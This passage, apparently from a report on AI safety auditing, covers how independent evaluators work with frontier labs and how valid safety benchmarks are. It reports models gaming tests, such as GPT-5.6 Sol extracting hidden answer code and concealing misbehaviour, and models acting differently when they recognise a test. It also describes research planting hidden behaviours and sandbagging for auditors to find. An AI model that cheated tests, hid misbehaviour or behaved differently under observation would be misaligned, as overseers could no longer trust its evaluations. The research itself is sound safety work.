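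METR is willing to publicly criticise the companies it depends on. In May 2026, it concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR had no fee to lose, so this is some evidence that refusing company money helps an auditor stay independent, though nobody knows what a paid evaluator would have written about the same report.

In October Anthropic greatly expanded METR's access, giving six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remained off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six work separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with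 Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, though it admitted that the parallel was imperfect. Bank examiners work for the regulator, and a bank can't remove them over findings it dislikes, but no law requires Anthropic to keep METR.

### Who controls the report

Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". In October, however, a Reuters article in The Indian Express reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over publication. Two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October the companies were still asking for strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly softened its position towards some evaluators.

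Anthropic replied that the account did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of any report. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

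Even if both companies are telling the truth, a report could still leave out an important fact. A contract seen by Reuters barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The developer can therefore keep a fact out of a report by classing it as confidential, without asking to approve the rest. Details of how a company trains a model, for example, may be valuable to a competitor and also explain why the model deceives people.

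The METR and Redwood report on the Hugging Face attack shows how softer pressure can work. The investigators disclosed that they had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing, and they stood by their findings. But they also said they had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. That risk gave even investigators who care only about safety a reason to be careful about how harsh the report was.

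On 15 October Anthropic announced three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can redact some material. METR is at the highest level, which has similar publishing rights and access close to an employee's. Evaluators at the upper two levels can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, started at the lowest level by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

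Requiring approval may be reasonable while a new evaluator learns which facts would help an attacker. But the company also uses this period to decide whether the evaluator earns more freedom, which gives an evaluator that wants more freedom a reason to be agreeable. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing the criteria for that decision and letting someone else apply them.

Scripps News reports that Anthropic's redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe its estimates in another review, of the company's pace of progress. METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had commercial as well as safety reasons to care about the wording. McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the review had begun well before the embedded evaluations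 and was separate from them, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

An evaluator inside a company depends on employees who will explain what the documents leave out. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

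In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak, Balesni and Wang all disputed OpenAI's reasons for firing them. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. OpenAI cited Wang's access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for her work and had been unable to get the IT staff to remove it.

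OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Research leaders wrote that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement reproduced in the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They gave no details because they generally keep employment matters private.

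Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company that holds model weights and details of software flaws must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and privacy can be a good reason not to explain a dismissal. But employees who saw METR's main contact lose his job could reasonably become cautious with the next evaluator, even if OpenAI was justified. Clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations would help under either account, and *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, reports that the three asked OpenAI for them.

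Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its embedded assessments on 16 November. Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment and give evaluators "employee-like access". The four agreements are considerably narrower, although they cover important subjects:

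| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site; OpenAI and Transluce intend a second visit of about eight weeks in 2027 |
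| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and alignment tests check whether a model does what its developers intend. Most of these details come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the agreements at length, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

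Apollo has published some fairly strong protections for its independence. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not redact information merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions weaken its report. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may tell readers so.

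OpenAI also has a list of staff Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with bad news may not want the company to know about the meeting. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. They can ask to speak to more people. OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

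Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the magazine has a conflict of interest too, but OpenAI itself acknowledges in a footnote that the METR study is narrower than the one METR proposed.

None of the four agreements calls for the assessor to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. This is a larger gap than the missing Slack access, because the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI had followed those commitments, and these assessors could do excellent work without answering that question.

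The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, according to thezvi. The refusal suggests that money doesn't easily sway Goodfire's managers. But Goodfire also helps OpenAI repair its models, which makes it partly a supplier, so readers have reason to treat its reports with some caution.

### Would auditors compete to be lenient?

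Scholl expects the problem to get worse if auditing becomes a competitive market. He criticises Fathom's plan for licensed verifiers, which would let a developer choose the firm that certifies it. He argues that these firms would apply the minimum rules and compete on speed and cost, because anything stricter would lose business. Someone buying a building usually wants it to meet a strict fire code, but an AI customer might not mind a lenient verifier if most of the possible harm would fall on other people.

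He doesn't think penalties would correct this. The accountants of FTX, a collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, received a fine of $745,000, less than Brundage and colleagues expect a single AAL-2 audit to cost. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, did lose its customers, but governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain.

Supporters of licensing can reply that the government would take away a bad verifier's licence, but Scholl points out that rating agencies had government certification too. This objection is serious if the government judges a verifier only after a catastrophe. Having a second team repeat some of the verifier's work would weaken the objection, because officials could then find a careless audit before anything goes wrong.

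The Gujarat experiment supports Scholl's account of the problem, since auditors whom the plants chose and paid reported falsely on a large scale. Scholl objects to random assignment because it would destroy the competition meant to produce better tests. The experiment gives some reason to doubt this objection, since Gujarat's auditors became more accurate when they could no longer compete for clients. But they were measuring smoke with established methods, while AI auditors still have to invent many of theirs, so losing competition could do more harm in AI.

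A government could keep some competition by assigning more audits to firms whose earlier findings held up when a second team repeated the work. Firms would then compete to be accurate rather than to please the companies they audit. The government could also fund research into better tests separately. Officials might not be able to judge accuracy well enough, particularly for rare dangers.

### Funds, assignments, contracts and careers

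A pooled fund would weaken the link between a developer's opinion of an auditor and the auditor's income. Each developer could pay a fixed share of its revenue, whoever audited it and whatever the auditor found. But if the developers ran the fund, they could still deny a troublesome auditor work, so somebody else would have to control the spending. METR's experience suggests that an auditor with its own money will still worry about losing access. A fund would be more effective if the law required developers to give access to the auditors it paid for.

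Random assignment would stop a developer from seeking out a favourable auditor. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would have assigned credit rating agencies to rate new securities, but Congress reduced the plan to a study, and issuers still choose their agencies. In AI, some auditors lack the skills or security arrangements for particular work, so random assignment would have to be limited to qualified firms. A fixed term of perhaps three years would give embedded evaluators time to learn how a company works, and they would have less reason to please the developer if it had no say in renewing their term.

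Developers could publish their contracts with evaluators now, without waiting for a new institution. Apollo and Transluce have already described many of their terms, so critics could quickly compare them with Altman's promise. Publishing the contracts would show readers who approves the report, what the company can remove and whether it can end the work early, though it wouldn't make an evaluator independent. In September OpenAI endorsed disclosing methods and conflicts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A short delay can protect the public while engineers repair a flaw, but the contract should set a deadline so that the company can't keep postponing the report.

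Past or prospective jobs with a developer can compromise an evaluator's independence even when the developer pays no fee. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer next year may avoid offending it, and one who has just left may be judging former colleagues' work. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a public company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods. Long cooling-off periods would make it harder to recruit AI evaluators, because many qualified people work for the developers and may refuse a job that keeps them from going back.

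According to Reuters, AI companies have discussed preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The rule would protect trade secrets and might do little harm if it applied only to individuals. If it applied to whole auditing firms, each would have just one developer as a client and would find it harder to publish something that client disliked.

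## Do the tests measure the risk they are meant to measure?

An auditor can be independent of the company, see everything it asks for and still give false assurance if its tests do not measure the danger. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as having high construct validity if its score is good evidence for the claim that someone bases on it. Validity therefore depends on the claim as well as the score. For example, a good mark in a written driving test is evidence that a learner knows the rules of the road, but not that the learner can park.

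### From a score to a claim

Take the claim "this model does not help novices make a biological weapon". Nobody can test it directly, because that would mean asking novices to make one. A company usually gives the model a set of biology questions instead and argues from the score to the risk. The argument has several steps, and a fault in any of them can break it:

| Step in the argument | How it can fail |
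|---|---|
| The score reflects what the model can do | The marking is wrong, the model has seen the answers, or the testers didn't get its best work |
| The questions cover the knowledge the task requires | They cover facts that are easy to ask about and leave out the hard parts |
| A model that answers badly would be little use to a novice | The novice needs help of a kind that the questions don't test |
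| The skills in the test stand for the whole project | A real project has stages that the test leaves out |
| The result still holds after release | Users add tools or find better methods, or the model behaves differently outside the test |

Researchers assess whether a test covers every important part of its subject (content validity), resembles real use (ecological validity), and predicts later performance (predictive validity). *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) adds inference validity, which concerns what conclusions a result supports. A company can therefore draw an unsupported conclusion from a benchmark that measures biological knowledge well.

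A very low score supports the company's claim if every step in the argument holds. A high score removes that support, but it doesn't show that the model would help a novice, who also needs practical skill and a laboratory. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so those results couldn't show whether the models would help a novice.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

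Researchers can check part of a test's validity by comparing its scores with those from other tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as an example. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). A safety benchmark fails the second check if it ranks models in the same order as a test of general ability.

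Ren and colleagues ran that check on a wide range of safety benchmarks. They began with 12 benchmarks of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and collected the scores of 26 chat models. They rescaled each benchmark to the same average and spread, so that none counted for more just because its scores varied widely. Then they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most:

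capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark and w is that benchmark's weight. This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results.

Finally, Ren and colleagues compared the models' order on the capability score with their order on each safety benchmark, where they had arranged the scores so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the 12 general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

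| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
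| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts that try to defeat its refusals | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks hazardous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in the study closely tracked capability or the computing power used in training. A company could raise its scores on the first four benchmarks in the table just by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, so a company that published its ETHICS score but left out its sycophancy score would seem to be making steady progress on safety.

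ETHICS tests whether a model knows what people consider right, while MACHIAVELLI tests what it does in a game. A model's behaviour can differ considerably from what it knows people consider right. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of tests for AI systems that act through tools, found several benchmarks on which agents recognised an unsafe action and took it anyway.

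Sometimes the choice of formula decides whether a score tracks capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it gives a confidence of 70%. Across language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. For a model that is right a proportion p of the time and always gives the same confidence c, the Brier score comes to:

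(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

Only one component of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is right 90% of the time with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time with 60% confidence. But their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better). A company that compared them by Brier score could present the first model as better calibrated when it is only more accurate.

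A benchmark with a strong correlation can still be useful. A more capable model may really repeat fewer myths, which benefits its users whatever the cause. But the score is then poor evidence that the company did anything for safety beyond building a stronger model. WMDP's strong negative correlation isn't a defect, because one would expect a better-informed model to have more hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a weak correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. A test that gave random scores would also have a correlation near zero. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations as training methods change, and the models they tested are now at least two years old.

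A later study of agents, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), notes that Ren and colleagues didn't run the same models repeatedly in matched agent set-ups. In its own tests, a model's rate of completing harmful tasks was almost unrelated to its ability to recognise harmless activity, although this result was unstable in small groups of models. It also reports that the agent review team compared 12 models on four benchmarks and found that the benchmarks agreed poorly. The benchmarks may measure different parts of safety, or some may measure it badly, but a company that can choose among them can probably find one that its model does well on.

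Of 40 benchmarks for agents' behaviour in the review's catalogue, 34 used a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and 24 measured safety alone. Without a measure of usefulness, it is hard to tell a careful agent from an incompetent one.

### How researchers build benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how well researchers establish validity when they create a benchmark. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences, narrowed 46,114 articles to 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language model benchmark, and had 29 experts review them.

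Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

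Without estimates of statistical error, readers can easily mistake a chance difference for progress. If one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 84, the standard error of the difference is about five percentage points, so chance could well explain the gap.

The choice of questions can also mislead. Some benchmarks reuse problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers. A safety benchmark that reuses questions from a biology exam likewise reflects what the examiners found convenient to ask.

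The review has weaknesses. Two reviewers read only 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out tests that companies built and used without peer review, and those tests may be better or worse.

### Tests that reject correct answers

Even careful preparation doesn't guarantee a sound test. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to repair faults in real software, and hidden tests check the repair. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Developers then quoted scores on it for about 18 months. The test was supposed to measure an ability that OpenAI tracks under its safety framework.

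According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers later re-examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One hidden test required a function name that the task never mentioned. Another task described one bug, but its tests checked for fixes to three.

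The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI selected, so it amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. If the rest were sound, a model that couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score at most about 84%. The best reported score was 80.9%, so the benchmark had little room left to distinguish between strong models.

Other errors made scores too high. OpenAI tested one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions, presumably because these were in their training data. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A model could therefore pass because it remembered the answer, or fail even though it had done the work correctly.

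OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. The two audits support the case for internal review, since OpenAI exposed faults in tests it had recommended to others. They also show that a flawed test can remain the industry's standard for a long time.

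### Three scores for one model

Even when the tasks are sound, the result can depend on what the testers count as success. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

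| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. Only five of the 228 tasks in the test set take 16 hours or more, The Decoder reports.

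Whether a test should count cheating as success or failure depends on the claim the result is meant to support. An employer who wants to know how much work the model can do honestly should count it as failure. Someone worried about what the model could achieve by any means might count some of it as success, but a model that can find the answer to a test may have no answer to find in ordinary work.

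METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. This may well be right, but METR had to use its judgement, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. A company that wanted to reassure people could have quoted only the 11.3-hour figure.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a scoring choice that completely hid an improvement. OpenAI tested two of its models, o1 and the newer o3, on a virology benchmark that asked for one correct option per question, and both scored 59%. The benchmark's developer, SecureBio, later used a harder format in which the models had to identify every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The questions had changed slightly, and OpenAI could not have known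 SecureBio's recommended method, which appeared after OpenAI's report. But a reader of that report would have concluded that o3 knew no more about virology than o1.

### Novices in the laboratory

Researchers can test whether AI models that answer biology questions can also help novices in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did so in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading AI models without safety filters, while the other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

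Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. This was surprising because the models had outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it.

The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. So few people finished that the success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6 times the rate without it. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial because of the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. The people with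 AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the benchmark and laboratory results. Experts write most benchmark questions, but a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. The participants may also have lacked the skill to get the best results from the models. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn manual techniques more easily by watching someone.

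A company could truthfully report that the trial found no significant increase in novices' success. Taking this as proof of safety would be false assurance, because the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The trial is itself a proxy, since participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a complete project. It also tested models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

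### Models that recognise a test

Another problem with tests of behaviour, which Schuett raised, is that a model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that it can also make a model look worse than it is, since the model may behave badly if it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

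A model's recognition of a test doesn't by itself invalidate the result, since the model might have behaved the same way anyway. Experiments provide better evidence of whether recognition affects behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which awareness of the test did change the result. The researchers saw more covert behaviour when they suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation, and less when they introduced reasoning about being in an evaluation.

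The distortion could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the tasks it recognises as tests and in 5% of all others. If it recognises 90% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of about 0.6% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%), less than an eighth of the 5% rate in ordinary use.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measured how well models could distinguish tests from real use. Records of models at work helped the researchers separate clues in the artificial environment from clues in the task. Engineers can make the environment more realistic, but they can't always disguise the task. A model given the chance to do something catastrophic may reasonably suspect a test, because companies probably don't yet use models for work with such high stakes.

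*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. The refusal was more informative than a pass would have been, since readers at least learned how little the test results could support. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned more generally that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

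### Predictions and planted faults

People who rely on a test need evidence about the test itself, and one way to get it is to predict the result in advance. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began, and the forecasters had made numerical predictions. When both success rates came out near 6%, it was clear that the forecasters had underestimated the difficulty and overestimated how much AI would help. Without those predictions, people could easily have claimed afterwards to have expected the result.

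An AI company could similarly state, before releasing a new model, how often it expects the model to exceed its permissions, then publish the count from its monitoring three months later. If the real rate were ten times the forecast, readers would know that the company's tests were a poor guide, even if nobody had come to harm. The comparison would test some of the steps on which a forecast of catastrophe depends, though it wouldn't directly validate such a forecast, because catastrophes are too rare to count.

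Researchers can also test the auditors by training a model to have a fault and counting how many auditors find it. In a 2025 trial, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate, and three found it. This is encouraging, but with only four teams and one hidden objective, the true success rate for similar teams could be between about 20% and 99%.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tried the idea on a larger scale with automated auditors. Working mostly at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, they made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The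 researchers counted an investigation as successful if any of the ten guesses was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, which used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools for inspecting a model's internal calculations helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools. This complicates, but doesn't refute, the argument by Casper and colleagues that auditors need to see inside a model. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to use good evidence.

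These results are valuable because they estimate how often a faulty model would pass, which readers of a system card almost never know. Even with the best tool and ten guesses, the agent missed the planted behaviour 42% of the time. But every model had a planted behaviour, so the trial couldn't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a sound one. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions, but the tool helped little or not at all with the hardest group. Faults that arise by accident in ordinary training could be easier or harder to find than any of these. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which one team examined ten models for deliberate underperformance, also offers no quantitative guarantees.

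### Clear reports of weak tests

Reporting standards can make a test easier to criticise, but they don't make it valid. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria cover matters such as the number of questions, the marking and the performance of human experts. McCaslin and colleagues explain that the standard addresses the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation.

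Some of STREAM's criteria do encourage validation. A report should state what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong and whether the company set those conditions in advance. It should also predict how well models will perform in the near future. Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the standard. These were among the most detailed available, but none gave concrete conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had helped write STREAM, so they were judging the companies by their own standard, though they invited the companies' safety teams to object.

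In its report, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the other three. The comparison gives readers reason to ask how such results could be reassuring, though it doesn't show that the tests are valid.

### When a failure tells more than a pass

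Developers can reply that imperfect tests are better than none. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence about how safe its models are. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, cautioned that results often reveal little beyond the setting of the test, but he thought there was fairly strong evidence that current systems don't game their tasks to pursue a long-term goal.

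A flawed test is more informative when a model fails it than when a model passes. If a model helps a tester carry out an attack, the test has shown that it can, however poor the rest of the evaluation was. A pass shows only that these testers didn't find a problem. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, and a crude test fails 20% of the unsafe systems and 1% of the safe ones. A system that fails has a 69% chance of being unsafe (20 in 29), but one that passes still has about an 8% chance, only slightly below the 10% chance before the test.

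Short deadlines make a pass even weaker evidence that a model is safe. NPR reports that SecureBio disclosed it had four working days to test OpenAI's Astra before release. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

A failure is informative only if safe systems seldom fail. The faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified didn't meet this condition because they rejected correct work. A biology benchmark may not meet it either if a model "fails" by showing extensive knowledge, since the laboratory trial suggests that such a model may give a novice only modest help. A model that misbehaves because it treats its situation as a simulation might also behave better in ordinary use.

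METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour because the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents that the company then shared with METR. METR reasoned that the same practices would probably reveal more dangerous tendencies too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable for one model, but if people interpreted every result this way, no result could count against the company's monitoring. METR thinks evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether a model behaves better or only hides its misbehaviour better, and traditional tests before release don't give them that access.
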